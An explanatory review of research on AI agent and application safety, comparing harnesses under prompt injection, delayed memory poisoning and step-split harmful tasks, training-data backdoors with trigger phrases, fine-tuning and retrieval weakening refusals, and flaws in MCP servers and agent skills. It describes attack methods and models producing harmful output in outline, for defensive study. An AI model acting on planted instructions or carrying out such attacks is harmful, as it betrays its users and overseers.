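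At least one safety criterion was failed in 15.7% of runs. Failure rates ranged from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro across models, while harness averages ranged only from 14.5% for Codex to 17.5% for Claude Code. Among the eleven models that ran in every harness, the choice of model explained 75.5% of the variation in safety failures, and the choice of harness 4.7%.

Even that small harness effect came largely from runs in which the agent left no files, which is a different problem from paying an invoice twice. Koc and colleagues assumed that a run had left no files if it failed every criterion of its task. In four configurations, such runs made up between 10.2% and 18.9% of the total. Among runs that left files, the harness averages were between 14.3% and 14.7%.

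Some of the safety criteria also measure whether the answer is complete. In the tasks meant for public release, the most-failed criterion, which 79.5% of attempts failed, requires a plan that keeps a child's school pickup covered. An answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails. Koc and colleagues judged that an answer could also fail five more of the ten most-failed criteria in those tasks by not mentioning the relevant issue. Other failures are clearly accidents, such as the 40.3% of submissions in a task about freight charges that recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

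GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks and was also one of the models under test. Human graders checked a sample of its grades on safety criteria and confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures. The sample is small, but it suggests that 15.7% may be too high.

The lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and six of the 22 authors maintain OpenClaw, one of the harnesses compared. A finding that harnesses hardly differ is convenient for them, since OpenClaw had the worst average of the three in the injection test. However, the results show little sign that they favoured their own product, which came first for completed tasks by only 0.01 percentage points and third for safety.

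### Do the two results conflict?

The harness looks important in one study and almost irrelevant in the other, but Bai and colleagues didn't report how much of the variation it explains. Their grid is complete, so the method that Koc and colleagues used, a two-way analysis of variance, also works on it. The method treats each failure rate as a sum:

r_mh = μ + a_m + b_h + c_mh

Here r_mh is the rate for model m in harness h, and μ is the mean of the whole grid. The term a_m is the model's mean minus μ, and b_h is the harness's mean minus μ. The remainder, c_mh, comes from that particular pairing or from chance.

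GLM-5.2 in Nanobot is an example. The mean rate across the grid is 43.5%. GLM-5.2 averages 13.2 points below that and Nanobot 10.5 points below it, so together they predict a rate of 19.8%. The actual rate was 12.6%, and the 7.2-point difference is due to the pairing and chance. Squaring each of these terms and summing the squares over all twelve cells gives each one's share of the variation. The model accounts for 66.0%, the harness for 18.5%, and the pairing and chance for 15.5%.

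The model mattered more than the harness in both studies, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. The harness's share was still about four times as large in the test with attacks. This may mean that a harness matters more under attack than in ordinary use.

The shares alone are poor evidence for this reading because they depend on which models and harnesses are in the grid. In Koc and colleagues' results for completed tasks, the harness explained 0.36% of the variation with all eleven models but 16.5% with only the five best, even though the harnesses were the same. The five best models were more alike than the full set, so there was less variation for the model to explain.

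Removing a harness from the analysis can have a similar effect. Without OpenClaw, the harness share in Bai and colleagues' grid drops from 18.5% to 5.4%, close to the 4.7% for everyday tasks. Bai and colleagues ran OpenClaw at its lowest reasoning setting and left the other settings at the providers' defaults, so some of its poor result may come from the models doing less reasoning before acting and not from the harness's design.

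A better comparison is between the same model's failure rates in different harnesses. Under attack, each model's failure rate was 16 to 42 percentage points higher in its worst harness than in its best. Without OpenClaw, the differences were still 10 to 28 points. Repeating a configuration usually changed the rate by only a few points. In everyday tasks, the median difference between harnesses was 2.7 points, and only the three models with many empty runs in at least one harness had a difference above 4 points.

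Attacks also succeeded more often than everyday tasks went wrong, which left more room for attack rates to differ across harnesses. But the relative differences were also larger under attack, where a model's worst rate was 1.5 to 4.3 times its best, compared with typically about 1.2 times in everyday tasks. These comparisons moderately support the idea that the harness matters more under attack.

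A plausible reason for this is that a harness can label an outsider's text as untrusted or hold back a suspicious action, and both are more useful against an attacker than against a misread restaurant listing. In everyday tasks, all the harnesses give the model the same files, and most of the work is interpreting them.

The two studies can't establish this, however, because they also differ in almost every other way. They share only two harnesses, and in different versions; the injection test used OpenClaw from March 2026, and the everyday tasks used it from October. The models are mostly different. The injection test was graded on whether an attacker achieved a particular goal, and the everyday tasks on whether the agent broke any of several rules. A proper test would run the same tasks on the same combinations of models and harnesses, once with planted instructions and once without, and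 grade them in the same way.

### Harmful work in small steps

Three other studies partly test this reading, all of them with adversaries. In *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the adversary is usually whoever gives the agent its task, so the test is closer to a jailbreak than to prompt injection. Most of the 2,653 tasks disguise a harmful goal as ordinary work or split it into steps that each look harmless. For example, the agent might have to repair a program that will pass its tests only if the agent fills in harmful content.

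Six models ran in all three of the study's harnesses (Claude Code, OpenClaw and IFlow). By the same calculation, the model accounts for 31.2% of the variation, the harness for 36.2%, and the pairing and chance for 32.6%. The harness share is weaker evidence that the harness matters under attack than it looks, because it comes almost entirely from IFlow. Attacks there succeeded 83.5% of the time on average, compared with 54.9% in Claude Code and 57.2% in OpenClaw.

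The table shows how much the shares change when a few unusual results are removed. Every row except the one for everyday tasks with eleven models was calculated from the published rates.

| Test | Model | Harness | Pairing and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions, three harnesses | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Planted instructions, without OpenClaw | 82.4% | 5.4% | 12.2% |
| Everyday tasks, eleven models | 75.5% | 4.7% | 19.8% |
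| Everyday tasks, without the three models with many empty runs | 93.5% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Harmful work in steps, three harnesses | 31.2% | 36.2% | 32.6% |
| Harmful work in steps, without IFlow | 69.4% | 0.3% | 30.3% |

The choice between Claude Code and OpenClaw matters a lot for some models, even though the last row may suggest otherwise. Attacks on Kimi-K2 succeeded 24.6% of the time in Claude Code and 71.1% in OpenClaw. For its successor, Kimi-K2.5, the rates were 78.3% in Claude Code and 50.0% in OpenClaw. These differences go in opposite directions, so they cancel out in the averages. A developer can't rely on either harness being safer in general.

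Feng and colleagues also measured attacks on one model, Qwen2.5-Coder, over successive steps. After the first step, the attack success rate was 33.5% in Claude Code and 29.9% in OpenClaw. After three steps, it was 45.0% in Claude Code and 68.1% in OpenClaw. A test with only one request would have missed most of the difference between the harnesses.

The paper describes success rates as consistently higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, but its tables show the opposite for three of the six models. It also gives two different final rates, 57.8% and 43.0%, for Qwen2.5-Coder in Claude Code. The differences between the two applications for the two Kimi models are larger than that discrepancy, so they are probably real, but a share calculated from these tables is only a rough estimate.

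### Attacks that wait for a later task

*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that take effect only after a delay. For example, an agent might read a poisoned document on Monday, save part of it to memory, and act on it on Thursday when the user asks for something harmless. The 328 cases also cover other places where a harness keeps information between tasks, such as skills (reusable instructions for a type of job) and summaries of earlier sessions.

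Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.96% of the time in Codex and 16.93% of the time in Claude Code, about four times as often. When Zhang and colleagues kept Claude Code and changed the model, the rates ranged from 1.27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.26% for MiniMax M2.5, a more than fortyfold difference. This again suggests that the harness matters under attack but the model matters more. However, the comparison is uneven because it covers two harnesses and six models, and each case ran only once.

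Zhang and colleagues also used each harness's most permissive approval settings, so that no run had to wait for a person. Many developers do the same to save time. But asking a person before a risky action is one of the main ways a harness can stop an attack, so the results may understate how much protection a harness could provide.

Another of their experiments kept the model and the harness fixed and changed one part of the attack at a time. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code on 279 cases, and the attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time. The rate fell to 2.5% when the researchers prevented the planted content from persisting, and to 1.8% when they let it persist but removed it before the later task.

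This is better causal evidence than a comparison of whole harnesses, because only one thing changed. It shows that controlling stored information can block most of these attacks without changing the model. The researchers knew exactly what to remove, but a real application would have to recognise the planted content or regularly delete its memory, which would also delete things the user wants to keep.

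### Separating safety from incompetence

An agent can look safe because it is too incompetent to complete the attack. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each of 212 risky programming tasks with a harmless task that requires similar work. A run only counts towards the safety score if the same model and harness can complete the harmless task. Programs, rather than another model, then check whether harm occurred, for example by testing whether a fake secret reached the attacker's server.

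The study covered 51 combinations of eleven models and five harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the harmless versions of the tasks but caused harm in 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted. The harness affected safety more for strong models than for weak ones, which were vulnerable in every harness.

If this is right, the importance of a harness depends on the model as well as on whether there is an attacker. A strong model may use a warning or a label that a weak model ignores. The everyday tasks don't show the same pattern, since the three models that completed the most of them had safety failure rates that differed by less than 3 points between harnesses. Both findings fit the idea that a harness matters most when a capable model is under attack, but the programming tasks included no comparison without attackers that could confirm it.

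The finding about weak models may also partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. They adjusted most tasks until a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, caused the harm in a simple harness and could also complete the twin. Other weak models are likely to cause the harm on these tasks too, whichever harness they use.

### Every harness came from people who build them well

OpenAI and Anthropic have years of experience with their own models, and the open-source harnesses in these studies are established projects. Specialists built even the simplest one, Mini-SWE-agent in the programming tests, and kept it small on purpose. A comparison of Codex with Claude Code is therefore between two expert products. The gap between either of them and a beginner's first application could be much larger, but none of the five studies measured it.

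The researchers also made many of the decisions that an application developer would normally make. They chose which tools the agent could reach, kept each run separate from the others and used fake credentials. They did not connect a model to a customer database without access controls, which Webster says is one of the mistakes he sees most often. The small harness effect in everyday tasks is therefore not evidence that this mistake would be harmless.

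A developer who uses an established harness benefits from some of its makers' expertise but still has to configure it. The injection attacks worked best during configuration, and a beginner may be more likely than an expert to let an agent copy the settings from an online guide. Researchers could measure the effect of experience by asking developers with different amounts of it to build the same product on the same model, then attacking the results. They would also need to vary fine-tuning and retrieval, which all five studies left out of their comparisons.

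## Experiments on inherited flaws and on changes application developers make

A developer who builds on someone else's model inherits its flaws, and may add new ones by fine-tuning it or connecting it to documents. Researchers study these problems by planting a flaw in a model or making one of these changes, then comparing the result with an unaltered model.

### Poisoned training data

Providers train models on more text than anyone could read, much of it from the public web. In data poisoning, an adversary slips their own documents into that text, usually to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase, called the trigger.

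In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor in a model. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Larger models got more clean text, as is normal. The team trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and runs with different amounts of clean text.

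Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments. These documents were meant to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Gibberish is fairly harmless, but researchers can measure it while a model is still in training. They usually can't measure a more dangerous backdoor, such as one that switches off refusals, until the model has learned to follow instructions.

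The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, a number one person could plausibly write. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed the same share in both, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

The experiment can't show whether 250 documents would be enough for the largest commercial models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly faded as training on clean text continued. A subtler behaviour, such as favouring one company's drug, might take more documents. The researchers put the documents into the data themselves,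 whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the provider's filters.

The researchers also tested a worse behaviour in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on examples in which it refused harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A developer who buys training examples from a contractor therefore can't count on a large dataset to dilute a few bad ones.

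Ordinary safety tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Their backdoored model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful test requests, not much more than the original model's 1.8%. When they added the trigger, three nonsense words, to each request, the backdoored model's rate rose to 63.3%.

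### How well refusals withstand pressure

An application also inherits its model's resistance to jailbreaks, which is easier to test than a backdoor. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 Japanese-language conversations about medical ethics. In a typical conversation, the user moves from an acceptable question to a harmful one over three messages. Two other language models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

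The median score for all answers fell from about 9.5 after the first message to 5.5 after the third. Several specialised medical models ended below 4. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9.

The researchers used refusals from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, to decide which questions to keep, so Claude Sonnet 4's own score may be too favourable. This doesn't apply to Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5. More importantly, Liu and colleagues prepared the conversations in advance, whereas an expert attacker would read each answer and adapt, perhaps for days. The scores therefore don't show how long any of these models would resist such an attacker, but they do show that the choice of model can make a large difference before a developer writes any code.

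### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of instructions and answers that are not meant to teach anything harmful. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that received a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
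| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The Llama-2 experiments used the officially recommended settings. Higher learning rates, which make each training step change the weights more, and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage. A developer who knows how to choose these settings can probably limit the damage, but the recommended ones didn't prevent it.

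Qi and colleagues then tried to fix this by mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data. With 250 refusals, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, so the extra examples didn't help. The model was still about four times as likely to give a harmful answer as before fine-tuning.

These models are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues compared two medical models, which other developers had built from Qwen3 models, with the originals. The safety score dropped from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after training on school mathematics problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful material.

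Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general-purpose originals. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Knowing how to fine-tune a model for medicine evidently doesn't guarantee that it will still refuse harmful requests.

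Most of this research counts refusals, which matter less to the clinic's notes tool than accurate summaries do. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), which is closer to the clinic's problem, reports that a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B was worse than the original at handling contradictory information in a case, and that patients' demographic characteristics affected its judgments more. Such a model could cause an accident without any harmful request. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the newer studies of fine-tuning all used open-weight models, most of them small, so they don't show how much the largest hosted models degrade when a customer fine-tunes them.

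Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that fine-tuning can make a model less safe, though this is their judgment and not a survey result. Their experiment shows why even a careful developer could miss it. Trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup caused surprisingly large differences in the results of a safety test, so a single good score may be luck. A developer can also inherit a model that someone else's fine-tuning has made less safe. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations can take a fine-tuned model from a public website and use it without repeating the original safety training.

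### Why this might happen

One explanation is that the model forgets how to refuse during fine-tuning. The training rewards it for doing the new task but not for keeping the weights that produced refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes this view and tries remedies from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without losing old ones.

The safety training may also have been shallow from the start. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) summarises research suggesting that it mainly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that has learned to begin with "I can't help" usually goes on to refuse. If fine-tuning teaches it to begin every answer helpfully, little may remain to stop it from complying with harmful requests.

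A third proposal is that the model still recognises a harmful request but no longer refuses it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes refusals to an internal routing mechanism that harmless fine-tuning disrupts, and argues that this also explains why developers can recover the lost safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) supports part of this idea, finding that fine-tuning suppressed refusals in models that process sound but left their detection of harm intact. If the same is true of text models, "forgetting" only partly describes the change, because the model can still detect harm, which is the harder part of the skill.

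The training examples may matter too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trained a model to answer harmless requests, written for the study, that it had at first refused. The aim was to find out when this training also makes the model answer harmful requests. The notes company could do something similar by accident. If its model refused to summarise files that mention an overdose, the obvious fix would be to train it on summaries of such files, but the model might then also become more likely to discuss lethal doses with anyone who asks.

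Several of these explanations may be true of the same model, but they suggest different repairs, and some repairs have drawbacks. The method in *RefusalGuard* restricts how fine-tuning may change the model. It preserved refusals much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but in a test on Qwen2.5-7B with harmful training data, accuracy on the mathematics problems was 63.5%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

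### Retrieval with safe documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, found that retrieval often weakens a model's refusals, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. Unsafe answers became much more common in eight of the models. In about 95% of cases, the researchers' automated judges considered all the paragraphs safe.

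The table shows how often five of the models gave an unsafe answer.

| Model | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Gemma-7B seems to have become safer when given safe documents, but it was bad at using documents in general. In a separate test, it refused 22.2% of harmless questions, while no other model refused more than 4.7%.

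An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave after receiving safe documents. Some models had used harmless information in harmful ways, such as turning a text about police GPS trackers into advice on avoiding pursuit. Others had added dangerous details from their own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources is too different from the situations in safety training for the refusals to carry over, but they didn't test this. The prompts with documents also contained different instructions from those without, so the documents may not be the only cause of the unsafe answers.

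Also, some of the "safe" paragraphs may have contained the harmful answer. The researchers counted a paragraph as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed, so a harmful paragraph that either judge missed went into the safe group. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, avoided this problem by choosing the documents themselves. They gave five open-weight models Wikipedia articles that contained the answer to a harmful question, articles on the same subject without the answer, or articles on unrelated subjects.

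All five models gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were related but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers at about their normal rate or below it, and Phi was slightly above its normal rate. Only Qwen-2.5-7B was still much more harmful than without documents. Unrelated documents made every model safer, so a longer input alone can't explain the effect.

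### When a warning makes things worse

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that eight open-weight models complied more with harmful requests, on average, after fetching a web page about the harmful behaviour, even when the page warned against it. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 without a page, 2.91 with a page that supported the behaviour, and 2.25 with a page that warned against it. In one case, a page about evacuating a building led a model to write a bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page.

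The researchers describe the increase, ΔH, with a simple sum:

ΔH = α + βB + γs

Here α is the effect of having any page on the subject. B is 1 if the model fetches the page in response to the harmful request, and 0 if it fetched the page earlier for a harmless reason. The page's stance, s, runs from 0 for a warning to 1 for a page that supports the behaviour. The published averages give about 0.22 for β and 0.66 for γ. A warning page raised the score by 0.45, which leaves about 0.23 for α. By this rough calculation, half the effect of a warning comes from its subject and half from the timing.

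Nawal and colleagues think a page on a dangerous subject brings up related knowledge the model already has. When they hid the subject's keywords, the model refused again, and pages on unrelated subjects had almost no effect. They explain the timing as a kind of commitment, in which a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has fetched a page in response.

The choice of models explains much of why this seems to contradict the finding that most models return to normal when the documents lack the answer. Four of the eight models that Nawal and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Warning pages raised the scores of those four by an average of 0.70 points and those of the other four by 0.20. Gemma-3-12B, which was in both studies, didn't become more harmful in either. Among closed models, the effect was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.61 for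 Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers who add retrieval should therefore test the model they use.

The easiest remedy, adding a line to the system prompt that tells the model to be careful, didn't reliably help in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025). Nawal and colleagues did somewhat better by having the application fetch the page before the model saw the harmful request. This lowered the average score from 2.66 to 2.44, with no loss on ordinary trivia questions. But 2.44 is still well above 1.80, and the change made matters worse for DeepSeek-V3.

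### Testing the finished application

The effects of fine-tuning and retrieval vary so much between models that a provider's test results are weak evidence of how a modified product will behave. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tests whole applications instead. The tester sends prompts to the application and judges the replies, without needing to know which model, filters or documents the application uses.

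The team first decides what would count as a failure for its product. GovTech worries about chatbots that give unqualified legal or medical advice, or that appear to take a political side, because people may trust a government chatbot more than other chatbots. It wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used templates for common attacks to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. The safety score is the share of replies that are safe.

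GovTech tried this on two public chatbots before their release. Goh and colleagues say the tests revealed risks that the developers could then address, but they give no before-and-after figures, so the pilot shows that the method is practical but doesn't show how much safer it makes a product. They also warn that a perfect score doesn't mean there is no risk, and that the score doesn't measure usefulness. A chatbot that refused every question would score very well. The prompts were single messages, so a model could pass this kind of test even if its scores would drop by the third message of a conversation, as some models' scores did in the Japanese study.

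A small company could reuse such prompts, but it would still have to choose to run the tests. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers can build applications on general-purpose models so quickly that they won't always check the applications' quality.

### Filters and permissions

Filters can remove much of the harm that retrieval adds. Nawal and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to check each answer before the user saw it. Harmful answers made up 5.1% of the results with retrieval and 3.6% without it, compared with 47.1% and 28.7% in their main experiment, which had no filter. The filter also flagged some acceptable answers as unsafe, with a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%. The requests in this test were harmful, so these wrongly flagged answers presumably included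 some refusals. The rate for ordinary users could be much lower, but a developer would have to measure it.

The filter's placement matters a great deal. When Llama Guard checked only the web pages, it flagged 39.4% of those that supported harmful behaviour and 18.8% of those that warned against it. When it checked the request and the page together, it stopped 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones, so the true rate of false alarms on similar material is probably below about 0.6%. But when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the page, the filter stopped only 35.0%. Its decisions depended mostly on the request, so a user who words a request innocently has a good chance of getting past it.

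Narrow permissions, such as the notes tool's read-only access, don't depend on recognising a problem, so they still limit what a model with a backdoor or weakened refusals can do. None of these experiments measured how much harm such permissions prevent. Read-only access also makes more work for the doctor, who has to copy each summary into the record by hand. Permissions don't prevent the model from writing a wrong summary.

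### Who can repair what

Only the provider can remove a backdoor from a hosted model or fix its weak resistance to jailbreaks, because nobody else can inspect the training data or change the weights. A developer can add a filter or switch to another model, but the flaw remains for every other customer. A developer could in principle retrain an open-weight model, but would first have to know that something was wrong.

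Only the developer decides which documents the application retrieves and what the model may do. If the developer fine-tunes a downloaded model, only the developer can test the fine-tuned version, since the provider may not know it exists.

Making retrieval safe takes work from both the provider and the developer. The provider can include documents in its safety training, so that the model still refuses when it answers from documents instead of memory. The developer has to test the combination of model, documents and instructions that customers will use. Fine-tuning through a provider's own service also takes work from both. Qi and colleagues suggest that the provider could add refusal examples to every customer's data and test the model afterwards. In their experiment, such examples recovered less than half of the lost safety, so the developer would still need to run its own tests.

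## Scans of deployed applications and surveys of their developers

In those experiments, researchers built or configured the applications themselves. To learn what developers leave exposed in practice, security researchers search the internet for running software, or download published code in bulk, and test what they find. Several large scans cover MCP servers, which respond to a standard opening message and list their tools on request, so a program can recognise thousands of them. A finished product such as the clinic's notes tool is much harder to recognise from outside.

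An MCP server belongs to the application layer whether it comes from a model provider, an application developer or a volunteer whose code many applications use.

### Servers without a login

An MCP server can run on the user's own computer, where outsiders can't reach it, or on a web host. Suppose the notes company puts its laboratory server on a web host so that a model in the cloud can fetch blood results. Unless the company adds a login, anyone who finds the address can request the list of tools and call the one that returns results. The outsider needs no jailbreak or prompt injection, because they call the server directly, not through a model.

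In *Exposed by Design*, the independent security researcher Padilla (2026) looked for such servers in four rounds during July 2026. Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, including code-sharing sites, directories of MCP servers and search engines for internet-connected devices. A program sent each address the opening message and kept those that gave a valid reply. This search found 640 servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them for nine categories of flaw.

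Many of the tests send input that a carelessly written program would mishandle. One server let users search a document collection and pasted their search words straight into a database command. Padilla sent words that turned the command into a request for every row. The reply was much larger than usual, which confirmed the flaw without anyone having to read the documents.

After checking results by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers. The automated tests flagged more possible vulnerabilities, including 38 servers where an outsider's input might end up in a command to the machine or its database. Padilla hasn't yet measured how often these tests are wrong, so the 68 are more reliable. Padilla also counted 687 tools that run commands on the server's machine without requiring credentials. That count is based on the tools' descriptions, and one server can have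 several such tools.

Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to their account in another without sharing a password. A server without OAuth may still require a secret key, so this figure is not the share of servers with no protection. In the one round for which Padilla published a count of servers that let anyone call their tools, 106 of 464 (23%) did.

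The way Padilla chose servers also raised the 91.8% figure. Servers that rejected the opening message for lack of credentials were not tested, and the paper's ethics statement says that testing covered only servers with no authentication requirement. Most servers chosen this way will lack OAuth, regardless of how common it is on other servers.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate from an earlier and larger census. It started with 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines and confirmed 7,973 live servers, including many that demand credentials. Of these servers, 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed key and 30.45% used OAuth. Two researchers reviewed 100 of the confirmed servers and found only one that was not a real MCP server.

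Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations that didn't appear to hold sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, with more than 5,000 records, that somebody had left open by mistake. They don't give the sample size, so readers can't calculate how common such cases are.

Many servers are also short-lived. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Padilla thinks developers often start a server for a test and then shut it down. But the servers with the most severe ratings disappeared less often than the others (9 of 41, compared with 184 of 423), which suggests that a smaller share of them were short tests.

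### Servers with a faulty login

Zhou and colleagues also tested the logins of 119 servers that use OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw.

Suppose a doctor wants an AI assistant to read laboratory results through OAuth. The assistant first registers with the server and gives a return address. The doctor then opens the server's login page and approves the request. The server sends a short-lived code to the return address, and the assistant exchanges the code for a token, which it sends with each request for results.

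On 114 of the 119 servers, anyone could register any return address. An attacker could register their own website and send the doctor a link to the laboratory's genuine login page. If the doctor approved the request, the attacker would receive the code and could exchange it for a token and read the results. Seventy-two of the servers didn't display the return address, which might have alerted a careful doctor.

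OAuth also has a protection called PKCE. The program that starts the process invents a secret and must prove that it knows the secret before it can collect the token, so a thief who has only intercepted the code cannot collect it. On 81 servers, a program could skip PKCE or use a weak version of it.

The 119 servers are not typical of all servers with a login. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers where new programs can register automatically, because registering by hand with each server would have taken too long. Automatic registration is also the feature behind the most common flaw. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which were probably among the better protected. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about servers that accept registrations from strangers than about other servers.

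None of these login flaws involves a model, so a safer model wouldn't fix them. The scans support Webster's list of the mistakes he sees most often, which starts with missing access control. They can't support his ranking of the two layers, because they covered only application software and could find only application flaws.

### Searching code instead of live servers

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) automatically searched the source code of 39,884 open-source MCP server repositories for paths by which a user's text could reach a system command, a web request or a file operation unchecked. The software then wrote requests to an AI agent, observed how far each one got, and revised them until the agent triggered the flaw or the attempt failed.

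They confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was in Bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a computer for its user. Bytebot's file-writing tool inserted the file's path into a command that ran with administrator rights. An attacker could hide a second command in the path and take control of the container, the isolated environment in which Bytebot runs.

Sun and colleagues found about one vulnerability for every 376 repositories, while Padilla reported one for every six servers. These rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different methods. Sun and colleagues searched published code for three kinds of flaw and counted only those that an agent could trigger. Padilla looked for more kinds, communicated directly with running servers and tested mainly unprotected ones. These choices affect the rate so much that no single number describes how common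 vulnerabilities are in MCP servers.

Internet scans can't detect servers that run on the user's own computer, but these servers also carry risks, because they can often open any file the user can. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 21,097 servers from nine directories, classified 4,806 by purpose, and found that 787 of those (16.4%) could use the file system although their main purpose was something else. Many have a good reason for this access. For instance, a server that stores an agent's memories has to write files.

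To find real flaws, the researchers placed fake credentials outside the folders that a tool should need, then tried to make the tool return them. They confirmed 150 cases. In each one, the attack worked on an unprotected computer but failed when they ran the server in a sandbox, which restricts the files a program can open, and the tool's normal function still worked there. The person who installs a server can therefore contain this kind of mistake even if the server's author never learns of it, as long as someone works out which files the tool needs.

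### Skills that do more than they declare

Developers also extend agents with skills, which can contain code as well as instructions. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026), Wu, Li and Liu of the security company Palo Alto Networks compared the declared behavior of 49,943 skills in the OpenClaw directory with their actual behavior.

They describe each skill with two sets. D contains the capabilities that its description declares, such as reading files or using the network. A contains the capabilities that its code and instructions actually use. There are two kinds of mismatch:

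undeclared capabilities: U = A \ D

unused declarations: O = D \ A

A skill that formats discharge letters might declare that it reads files and sends email. If its code instead reads files and stored passwords, reading passwords belongs to U, the behaviors the skill doesn't declare, and sending email belongs to O, the declared behaviors that its code doesn't perform.

Wu and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of the skills. Of the 250,706 mismatches, 46% were unused declarations. The researchers suspect that developers copied templates listing permissions their skills never needed. An undeclared capability is more serious because a user who installs the skill has no warning of it.

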